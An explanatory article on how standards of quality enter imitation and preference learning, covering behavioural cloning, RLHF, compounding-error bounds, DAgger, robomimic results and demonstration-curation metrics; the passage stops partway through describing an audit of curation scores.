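# Specifying what counts as a good demonstration in imitation and preference learning

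## What are demonstrations and preference data, and where does a standard of quality enter?

Developers teach many AI systems by example. A person does a task while a computer records it, or compares two attempts by the system and marks the better one. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to fit what the person did or chose. Robot arms learn to grasp objects this way, and the language models behind chatbots learn to answer questions. The approach is most attractive where nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can do but few could state as a rule.

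A demonstration is a recorded example of a task for a learner to learn from, and whoever produces it is the demonstrator. A preference label records that someone judged one output better than another. Both are useful only if the demonstrators worked well and the labelers chose well, which depends on the project's standard for what makes one demonstration or output better than another. Sometimes the standard is written in a document, but often it is unwritten and implicit in a decision about whom to hire or in an assumption of the training algorithm.

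### Learning by copying

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected hundreds of recordings of a simple task, moving a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. The demonstrators, or operators, steered a robot by remote control. Each recording is a sequence of situations (the position of the arm, the gripper and the can, or camera images of them), each paired with the action the operator took.

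A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The algorithm compares the network's proposed action with the operator's, changes the network slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. After training, the network controls the arm by itself. Nothing in the procedure refers to a can or a bin, so the goal of the task enters only through the operator's movements. A policy that copies those movements closely may still fail. *Physical AI* notes that success also depends on whether the recordings cover the situations the robot later encounters.

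Language models learn from demonstrations in much the same way, by behavioural cloning with words in place of arm movements. Before this training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large untuned model that was given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It produced the right name and then went on to executive orders and plant breeders' rights. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers use supervised fine-tuning. Annotators (people paid to write, rate or compare outputs for training) write good answers to a set of questions, and the model trains to predict those answers piece by piece.

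Suppose one of the questions comes from a user who took two painkiller tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and wants to know how many more to take. The annotator might state the maximum daily dose and how long to wait between doses. She might instead ask what else the user has taken, since other medicines can contain the same drug. Either answer is a demonstration, and the model will become more likely to produce the kind she writes.

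### Learning from comparisons

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that their research programme assumes people can, for many tasks, evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. If this holds, people can train systems on tasks they could not do themselves by evaluating outcomes, whereas demonstrations require somebody who can already do the task nearly as well as possible. They give yes-or-no questions as one exception to the assumption.

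*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the idea to short clips of behaviour, with a person choosing the better of two clips in place of a score from the environment. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then built a procedure at OpenAI that became the standard recipe for chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, which the team used for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers and tends to give preferred ones higher scores. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers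 more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces a simpler method with the same goal. It trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Both methods rely on the labels to define what counts as good. Developers can also get some of the comparisons from other AI models, although, as Lambert says, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems.

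In the painkiller case, an annotator might see one answer that gives a figure and another that instead asks about other medicines, and pick the second. The label records her choice but not her reasons, and it doesn't show that the chosen answer is good. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong.

### Four points at which a standard enters

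A standard of quality enters imitation and preference learning when developers choose who provides the data, instruct those people, check or filter their work, and choose a learning objective.

The choice of demonstrators matters even for a task as simple as putting a can in a bin. Mandlekar and colleagues had six operators of mixed skill record 50 demonstrations each, and grouped them by experience into a "better", an "okay" and a "worse" pair. A policy trained by plain behavioural cloning on the better pair's 100 recordings succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 57% for one trained on the worse pair's 100. (For a learner that copies, demonstration quality is narrower than skill and has its own formal definition.) For text, Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators with a screening test that measured sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting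 potentially harmful outputs. A project that hired pharmacists by exam results would get different answers about painkillers, quite possibly from the same instructions.

Instructions usually take the form of a guideline, a written document that tells demonstrators what to produce or annotators what to prefer. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data agree with the vendor on detailed guidelines that cover many corner cases and priorities. Those priorities can decide a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same careful annotator could therefore rank the two painkiller answers in opposite orders at the two stages. Instructions can also leave gaps for an operator to fill. "Put the can in the small bin" leaves open whether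 she may drop it from a height.

Teams can check the data after collecting it. A robotics team can discard recordings in which the can misses the bin. A team with annotators can compare their choices with gold labels, which are judgements by the project's own designers or experts. Choosing, weighting or discarding demonstrations in this way is called curation. It applies its own standard of quality, which may differ from the one in the instructions. Curation is also not always reliable. Bedi (2026) observes in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* that the automatic checks that mark a robot's run as successful are imperfect.

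The learning objective is the easiest of these points to overlook, because it looks purely mathematical. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally. Bedi writes that a policy trained this way "has no way to tell the good demonstrations from the bad", so it copies them all. A diagnostic dataset in Mandlekar and colleagues shows roughly how much this can reduce performance. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a failure, in which the can flies out of the bin. Behavioural cloning on all 200 recordings succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 95% for 200 recordings by a single experienced operator. Part of that gap may come from having only half as many successes to learn from, but the objective also had no way to account for half the recordings being failures.

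Preference learning makes a similar assumption, since its objective raises the score of whichever answer the annotator picked. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that assumes more. It adds demonstrations to the comparisons on the assumption that the human's behaviour is always better than the system's, which is reasonable early in training but no longer true once the system plays better than the person.

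### Result, person, and rule or judgement

Projects differ in what they mean by "good" at each of these points. They can define it by result, so that a demonstration is good if the can ends up in the bin. They can define it by person, so that a good demonstration is whatever the expert does. Or they can define it by rule or judgement, so that an answer about painkillers is good if the person applying the guideline judges that the answer meets it.

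A result is the easiest to check. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether the can ended up in the right place. Some text can also be checked automatically. Lambert describes preference data that developers build automatically by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. Somebody still has to choose the test, and the test can be wrong, but its outcome does not depend on what the demonstrators think of their own work.

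A standard that defines a good demonstration by who gave it is not independent of the demonstrator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as learning a policy from one or more "proficient agents", collectively called the expert. In the can-placing task, a count of successful placements can establish that proficiency. Where no result is available, developers have to judge proficiency by credentials, reputation or their own confidence, and they can check a demonstration only by asking the expert who gave it. The survey adds that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert, and that the learner can pick up the expert's errors.

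Some rules can be checked against a fact. Anyone with the medicine's leaflet can check whether an answer states the correct maximum dose. Other rules require judgment, such as whether the answer is helpful or gives harmful advice, which the annotators of Ouyang and colleagues could mark with a checkbox. Readers judge differently, and those annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A guideline narrows what the judges have to decide, but they still have to decide. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* faces this limit in measuring success. If a known reward function generates the person's preferences, researchers can add up the reward that the system earns. If not, they can only assess qualitatively how well its behaviour satisfies the person.

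A standard of quality based only on results would be convenient, but it would leave out a lot, including safety. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot policies on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks and found safety violations in successful runs. The hazards it monitors include letting go of an object too early and touching a clean bowl after raw food, neither of which necessarily changes where the objects end up. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, counts safe and unsafe successes separately. It also tracks how often the robot touches the relevant objects, because a robot that stays away from everything breaks no safety rule.

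A success rate also leaves out how the robot moved. In *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), two policies succeeded in 54% and 48% of attempts at a box-packing task. The slightly less successful one moved far more smoothly, with a quarter of the jerk (abrupt change in acceleration), and took paths less than half as long. Across eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate led in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures. Sometimes people care mostly about how the robot moves. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013) considers a robot that moves a knife with a person nearby, and it used an expert to score 1,300 movements from 1 to 5 on subjective preference.

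Developers can convert part of this into further tests. Huang and colleagues wrote rules that a program can monitor, for instance that a grasp must stay stable until release, and they used an American workplace-safety manual and food-hygiene code to decide which hazards to cover. This extends what a machine can check and seems worthwhile, but whoever draws up the list of hazards still has to use judgement. Even tests like these are hard to write for the painkiller answer. The natural result to check would be whether the user came to harm, but the developer will rarely learn this, and a frightening or useless answer might do no measurable harm.

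### When the people are the standard

For much training data, "good" means what the chosen people do or prefer, so nothing in the data can show that those people were wrong.

Suppose every annotator on the painkiller project prefers the confident answer with a figure, but the figure is dangerous for anyone also taking a cold remedy with the same ingredient. The annotators' labels agree, and a reward model trained on most of them accurately predicts the rest. The finished chatbot gives confident answers, which the annotators rate highly. Every measurement is good because each compares the annotators' preferences only with more of the same preferences.

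If annotators disagree, they cannot all be applying one standard correctly, but the labels aren't enough to tell who has departed from it. An annotator's criteria may also shift while judging. Taking a majority vote settles the disagreement only by treating the majority's judgment as the standard.

New judges help somewhat more. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred the new models to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had not seen with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the annotators they had trained on. These results are decent evidence that the preferences were not peculiar to the people who supplied the labels, but they cannot rule out a mistake shared by both groups, which came from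 the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing their models as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. Leike and colleagues had called the question of whose preferences should count obviously important, but left it outside the scope of their programme.

An error of this kind can be found only by checking the labels against something else. With the can, that check is part of the task. If the can is lying on the floor, an operator who believes the job is done is mistaken, however experienced she is. With the painkiller answer, somebody has to get the leaflet or call a pharmacist, and must have decided beforehand that the leaflet overrules the annotators.

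## What makes a demonstration good for a learner that copies it?

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into prediction. Whatever the learner takes from a recording passes through one formula, the loss, which training tries to make small. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

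Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ the operator took in it. The policy is a network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to that action. The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to whatever the operator did. All pairs carry the same weight, including those in which the operator made a mistake. Some policies output a single action without probabilities, in which case developers commonly minimise the squared difference between the policy's action and the operator's.

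### Pauses, mistakes and disagreements

Suppose an operator stops the gripper above the can for three seconds to check her aim, while the computer records ten times a second. The dataset gains thirty nearly identical situations paired with "stay still" and one paired with "go down". A policy that always takes its most probable action will stop there forever, because staying still leaves the situation unchanged. A policy trained on squared error averages the thirty-one actions and moves down at about a thirtieth of the proper speed. A policy that samples its actions from the learned probabilities waits about as long as she did, with no benefit. The operator didn't get stuck because she knew how long she had been waiting. Mandlekar and colleagues list among the general difficulties of human data that people may act on what they remember as well as on what they currently see.

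Small random errors do little harm in a large dataset. If an operator aims for the middle of a can and grips it a few millimetres to either side, the policy still learns to grip the middle on average. Habitual errors don't average out, so if she always grips too near the rim, the policy will too.

Averaging does the most damage when demonstrators disagree. Take a vehicle heading for an obstacle, with steering recorded as −1 for left and +1 for right. Half the demonstrations go left and half go right, and every one of them is safe. A policy that outputs the single steering value $a$ has an average squared error of

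$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, straight into the obstacle. The error there is 1, compared with 2 for either of the routes that people actually drove, so by this measure the crash is the best available imitation. More demonstrations in the same proportions would only make the policy more certain of it.

None of the drivers in this example made a mistake. A project could avoid the crash by telling every driver to go left (see the section on instructions to operators below), or by using a learner that can represent two answers at once. Mandlekar and colleagues' main policies output a mixture of several bell curves over possible actions. When the team replaced the mixture with a single action, success dropped markedly on the data from six operators, by 58% in relative terms on a task in which two robot arms hand over a hammer. A policy that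 uses a mixture also needs some way to stick to its choice, because if it picks afresh at every step, it may go left and then right.

### A small error rate over a long task

A policy can predict the expert's actions very well and still do badly when it acts on its own. For example, if it has a 1% chance of an error at each step and the errors are independent, it will complete about 37% of 100-step runs without an error ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and less than 1% of 500-step runs.

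How bad the other runs are depends on what happens after the first error. The 1% describes situations that the expert got into. An error can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where nothing in the training data constrains what it does, and a second error becomes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for the worst case:

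$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

A policy $\pi$ that learns by copying an expert $\pi^*$ satisfies $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$, where $J$ is the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the expert's situations. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that each error can affect. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the limit on the extra cost. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, that limit is 100, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound guarantees nothing.

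Ross and colleagues cite a worst-case example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. The program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, but when it has to rely on its own previous outputs, the formula for the example gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

### Why faultless driving can be a poor demonstration

ALVINN, an early neural network for driving, learned to turn a coarse camera image into a steering direction from recordings of a person driving on real roads. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained no examples of a vehicle steering back after drifting towards the verge. As Interactive Systems Labs' *Lecture ALVINN* puts it, if the human drives perfectly, "the network never learns to make corrections".

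The lecture describes a crude remedy in which the driver switched learning off, steered off course, then switched learning on again to train the network on the correction. This kept the swerve, a bad demonstration, out of the training data while including the recovery, a valuable one. The method was slow and unreliable because the driver had to think of enough different errors, and it could be dangerous in traffic. In the later remedy, people drove as well as they could, and the camera images were then shifted and rotated so that the vehicle appeared to be off course. The driver never faced those views, so her recorded steering was wrong for them and the developers had to calculate the right correction, which meant that she no longer set the whole standard for a good demonstration.

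Ross and colleagues saw the same failure in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated laps of a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to steer from the game image. More laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were alike. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so it never showed the learner how to get free when pressed against one. The learner sometimes ended up in that position and often stayed there, and more data from the planner did not help.

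Their solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. Then the learned policy acts, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. The data therefore include the expert's choices in situations that the learner reaches through its own errors. In the kart game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

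The guarantee changes as well. For DAgger it is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where the last term does not grow with $T$, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that the learned policies reach. The new quantity, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the damage grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 2$ and an error rate of 1%, the main term is 2 over 100 steps, against 100 before. If a mistake cannot be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

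DAgger is demanding for a human expert, who has to say what she would do in situations that she didn't create and perhaps would never have allowed. Some versions randomly switch control between the person and the robot during data collection. Belkhale and colleagues point out that this can feel unnatural and make the person's own control noisier, so covering more situations can lower the quality of the actions.

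### Is the length of the task really to blame?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute the view that copying must get so much worse on longer tasks. They study the logarithmic loss given at the start of this section, which is also the usual loss for language models. For a deterministic expert (one who always does the same thing in the same situation) they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

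$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ now stands for reward, so the left side is how far the learner falls short. $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The formula does not include the length of the task. If the reward is 1 for a can in the bin and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 however long the run takes. If the reward can be up to 1 at every step, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, which was guaranteed in earlier theory only for methods such as DAgger.

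The proof uses the chance of a disagreement per run, instead of the chance per step used in the older argument. A run under the learner's control looks just like one under the expert's until the first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. In the earlier arithmetic that chance was 63%. The quadratic bound is derived by multiplying the 1% chance of disagreement at each step. Foster and colleagues bound the chance per run directly, and show that it shrinks as demonstrations are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how long they are.

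This result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, and $|\Pi|$ stays manageable on long tasks only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task length when every step earns reward. If no candidate matches the expert, any remaining mismatch per step can also be multiplied by the task length, at least for the simpler loss that only counts disagreements.

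Foster and colleagues' experiments satisfy the first condition by design, since the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture. The imitator's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did increase in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer strings needing a more complex expert. A person who pauses to think, and who passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, is further from these conditions than any of the experts in the experiments. Foster and colleagues expect that interaction with the expert will often help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with length.

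Imitation is harder for robots because their actions are continuous quantities like angles and speeds. A policy can match an expert's choice of word exactly, but it will nearly always miss a steering angle by a small amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that deterministic policies then cannot achieve the closeness that earlier proofs require. They construct systems in which the effect of any single disturbance dies away, yet every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with length, relative to its error on the expert's data. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with the walker, which has continuous actions and showed no such growth, but it means that the favourable result for text may not carry over to robot arms.

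### Quality relative to an expert and an algorithm

If the same faultless laps can be good data for one method and poor data for another, quality can't be a property of the recordings alone. Belkhale and colleagues build this into a definition:

$$Q(\mathcal{D}_N; \pi_E, A) = -D_f(\rho_{\pi_A}, \rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \pi_A = A(\mathcal{D}_N)$$

An expert $\pi_E$ provides $N$ demonstrations, and the algorithm $A$ trains a policy $\pi_A$ on them. For each policy, $\rho$ describes how often it visits each situation when it acts. The divergence $D_f$ measures how much the two policies' distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The quality of the dataset is the negative of this divergence, so its maximum is zero, reached when the trained policy visits the same situations as the expert in the same proportions.

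Their Theorem 4.1 connects this to the actions. With $H$ for the length of a run and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice for $D_f$, it states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_A}, \rho_{\pi_E}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi_A}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A(\cdot|s), \pi_E(\cdot|s))\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the action divergence, which measures how far the policy's choice of action differs from the expert's in a given situation. Its weight falls from $H$ at the first step to 1 at the last, because an early departure has more time to lead to new situations. The average runs over situations that the learner visits, whereas the cloning loss covers only those that the expert visited, which leaves out the situations where ALVINN had trouble.

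The theorem also accounts for some familiar ideas about good demonstrations. If the action divergence is the same amount $d$ at every step, the right-hand side is $d(H+1)/2$, so a fast demonstration is better than a slow one, provided that the speed does not make the actions harder to predict. Consistency also helps, because even a simple policy can match the drivers when they all pass the obstacle on the left. The bound is not useful for a policy that outputs one exact angle, since any mismatch with a deterministic expert makes the divergence infinite.

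The second property in their analysis is transition diversity, the variety of situations that can follow from one situation and one action. Transition diversity is higher when a can slips unpredictably in the gripper than when it stays still. The operator then has to show what to do in many positions without becoming inconsistent herself. Too much variety in a small dataset leaves the examples thinly scattered. Belkhale and colleagues give a formula for how likely a new situation is to be close to a recorded one. If "close" means within one standard deviation of the noise, the chance is about 96% in two dimensions with ten recorded transitions. If the noise doubles and the distance stays the same, the chance drops to 55%. With fifty transitions at that higher noise level, it rises to 98%.

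They tested both properties with hand-written programs as demonstrators, so they could add noise deliberately. One task was to move a point around an obstacle, and the other was the Square task, in which a robot arm picks up a square nut and places it on a peg. Noise in the environment during data collection generally improved the trained policies, up to a point. Noise in the demonstrator's actions, set to produce the same spread of situations, gave only moderately worse policies when data was plentiful, but much worse ones when demonstrations were few, because the learner could not average the noise away. These results count against a common rule of thumb that a dataset should simply cover as many situations as possible.

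Deliberately disturbing an expert can still be worthwhile. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions as they are carried out. The noise pushes the system off course and the expert's next actions bring it back, so the recordings contain corrections that an ideal performance lacks. They prove that, if the expert can recover from disturbances, this prevents errors from growing exponentially without having to query the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does. In their simulation of a running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that rely on repeated queries. If the recording keeps the action the expert intended, the noise changes only the situations the expert faces, and the learner can copy the action directly. Recording the disturbed action instead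 means the learner has to average out the noise, which takes more data.

The definition measures how well behaviour passes from expert to learner, not whether the expert was any good. Suppose an operator parks the arm in a corner and leaves it there for every recording. Almost any algorithm will copy her perfectly, so policy and expert will spend all their time in the same place and the dataset will score zero, the highest quality possible. The same is true if an operator reliably throws the can on the floor. The definition also can't rank a skilled operator's recordings above a clumsy one's, because it compares each dataset only with its own demonstrator. A project still needs another standard, such as a test of success, to decide whose behaviour the learner should copy.

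How well a learner does with a set of demonstrations can't be measured until someone has trained a policy and run it, so researchers look for automatic quality scores that need only the recordings. Belkhale and colleagues tried a few simple measures on the human recordings of Mandlekar and colleagues, with mixed results. On the Square task, the variance of the actions was almost the same for the best and worst operators (0.062 and 0.061), yet policies trained on their data succeeded 36% and 2% of the time. The worst operators had gripped different parts of the nut, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that a step-by-step measure misses this. Length was more informative, since the worst operators' recordings averaged 350 steps and the best operators' averaged 190.

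### The same recordings with different learners

The clearest human evidence that quality depends on the learner comes from those recordings, which Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021 as part of a benchmark called robomimic. Each of the three skill groups contributed 100 demonstrations. Plain cloning chooses its action from the current situation alone. The alternative was a recurrent policy, which has a memory of recent situations. The success rates on the Square task, as Mandlekar and colleagues report them, were:

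| Training data | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse group | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay group | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better group | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the worse group's hundred recordings to the better group's lowered plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the recurrent policy from 66.0% to 73.3%, so whether they helped depended on the learner. Taking the additional hundred from the okay group rather than the worse group made a difference of ten points for plain cloning and less than one for the recurrent policy.

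Memory is a plausible reason. A policy that remembers how long it has waited can learn to end a pause, and one that remembers which way it started around an obstacle can keep going that way. Mandlekar and colleagues did not isolate the effect of memory, and the mixed datasets were also twice as large, so some of the recurrent policy's gain may come from having more data. The success rates are also imprecise. Each is the average, over three training runs, of the best rate reached at any point in training. For the recurrent policy on the mixed data, the spread between runs was about six points, nearly as large as the gain. On the can task, adding the worse group's data to the better group's also lowered plain cloning's success rate, from 83.3% to 76.0%, but the recurrent policy was already at 99.3% and had almost no room to improve.

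The operator's skill still mattered when the policy had memory. The recurrent policy reached 84.0% when trained on 200 recordings by one experienced operator, about eleven points more than when trained on 200 from the better and worse groups combined.

Robot learning has since moved on to other kinds of policy. Diffusion policies can represent several different ways of doing a task, and many policies now use action chunking, which means that they predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before looking again. Simchowitz and colleagues trained several of these on identical demonstrations from one of their deliberately difficult synthetic systems. Plain cloning with squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. The expert in this test was smooth and consistent, so the gain cannot have come from sorting out conflicting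 strategies. (Doing nothing at all eventually beat every learned policy, which gives some idea of how artificial the system is.)

Zhang and colleagues explain when chunking is enough. In a stable system, small disturbances fade, so if a policy doesn't react for a few steps, its last error can die away. A policy that reacts at every step can amplify that error. With chunking, ordinary expert demonstrations are then sufficient, even though they can be insufficient for a smooth policy that acts one step at a time. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because the policy only sets where the gripper should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. If the system is unstable without constant correction, in some cases no algorithm can avoid exponential errors by learning from undisturbed expert runs alone, so the demonstrations themselves have to change.

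## Can bad demonstrations be found after they are collected?

To curate demonstrations, a team usually has a program score each one, discards those with the worst scores, and trains the policy on the rest. The simplest score is whether the demonstration succeeded, but that often isn't enough. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) and *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) both report that discarding some demonstrations improves the policy even when every demonstration in the dataset succeeded.

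Ranking successful demonstrations requires a standard beyond success. This standard can be based on how the movement looks, how closely a demonstration resembles others, the errors a partly trained policy makes, or how often a policy succeeds after training on the data.

### How the movement looks

People who are new to steering a robot tend to overshoot, correct themselves and hesitate, so a program might find their recordings by looking for shaky movement. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a score of this kind. It takes the position of the gripper over time and treats each of the three coordinates as a signal. A Fourier transform splits each signal into oscillations, from slow to fast, and gives the strength $X_d(\Omega)$ of the oscillation at frequency $\Omega$ in coordinate $d$. The score adds up the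 squared strengths:

$$W = \sum_{d}\sum_{\Omega} |X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

Demonstrations with a low $W$ count as good, and the team discards those with the highest values. Ranking the demonstrations for one task takes about ten seconds, while two competing methods take five or six hours.

Sojib and colleagues tried this on the six operators' recordings in robomimic and on a second dataset, in which 15 non-experts did the same two tasks. Discarding half the data raised the average success rate from 58% to 74%, slightly more than the 72% they got by filtering on human labels of expertise. The largest gain was on the non-experts' can recordings, from 31% to 86%. They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave, with 15 to 20 demonstrations each. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the best-scoring 60% of a participant's recordings succeeded 38% of the time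 on average, compared with 15% when fine-tuned on all of them. But each participant's rates come from only 20 attempts, and for two of the five the gain was one more success.

The reason the score works is less clear. Sojib and colleagues say that it picks up jittery corrections, but the formula adds up all the frequencies, including the slow ones. By Parseval's theorem, that total is proportional to the sum of the squared positions, regardless of their order. Shuffling the time steps of a smooth recording would make the gripper jump about wildly but leave $W$ unchanged. As defined, $W$ therefore depends on how long a recording lasts and how far the gripper is from the coordinate origin. Novices' recordings are longer, and Belkhale and colleagues had already found length informative for the robomimic operators, so this might be enough to explain the good results. Sojib and colleagues found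 that their score beats path length and jerk, but comparing it with duration would be a better test.

On either reading, $W$ doesn't depend on what happens to the can. An operator who drops the can halfway through and continues along the same path gets the same score as one who delivers it. Sojib and colleagues accept that smooth failures can pass, and they deliberately left out task completion because failed attempts may contain useful recoveries.

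### Agreement with other demonstrations

Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, measure how much one person's demonstrations vary. For each demonstration, they calculate up to ten quantities, such as path length, jerk, joint effort and how early an observer could guess the goal. They then find the range of each quantity within each set of demonstrations by one person. A clustering algorithm divides the sets into two groups, and they call the group with the smaller ranges consistent. Because they compare ranges, a difficult task that makes everybody's path long doesn't count against anyone.

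Two studies compared models trained on consistent and inconsistent sets of demonstrations. In the first, 24 people guided a robot arm by hand to press buttons on a box. In the second, 30 people used another arm to move a bottle without spilling it. Models trained on consistent sets succeeded 76% of the time in the first study and 79% in the second, compared with 24% and 25% for inconsistent sets. At positions nobody had demonstrated, the success rates were 63% and 81% for consistent sets, compared with 22% and 49% for inconsistent sets.

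Consistency may not be the only cause. The inconsistent sets also had longer paths and more jerk, and in the button study they were most common among people's first attempts. Participants in that study began by forcing the robot's shoulder joint to its limit and later found an easier way around the box, so the consistent sets may also have contained a better technique. Because the measure compares each person only with herself, it can't detect when two consistent people do the task in incompatible ways, and someone who always grips the can too near the rim will get an excellent score.

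A nearest-neighbour score compares demonstrations across the whole dataset. The program describes each recording by a list of features, such as where the arm went and how much the actions varied, and finds the recordings with the most similar lists. The less similar these are, the lower the score. This can catch one operator's bad habit as long as few others share it. Sojib and colleagues point out that several curation methods assume most demonstrations are good, which may be false when novices supply the data. The same problem would arise with text. If most annotators answered the painkiller question with a confident figure, filtering by agreement would discard the few answers that ask about other medicines.

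### Testing seven scores on known defects

Researchers usually test each score on their own data, which makes the scores hard to compare. In June 2026 Bedi published an audit of seven scores, each based on either the recorded movement or its agreement with the rest of the data. A scripted controller in a simple simulator produced clean demonstrations of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi then damaged 40% of the demonstrations and hid the record of which ones from the scoring programs.

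In one version of the experiment, the defects were subtle: shaky actions, a fast tremor, a recording cut to about half its length, or a detour. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, so the object fell before reaching the goal. For each score, Bedi kept the top-ranked part of the data, drew exactly 150 demonstrations from it, trained a policy by behavioural cloning and ran it 50 times. The fixed number ensured that no score could do better simply by keeping more data. Bedi ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

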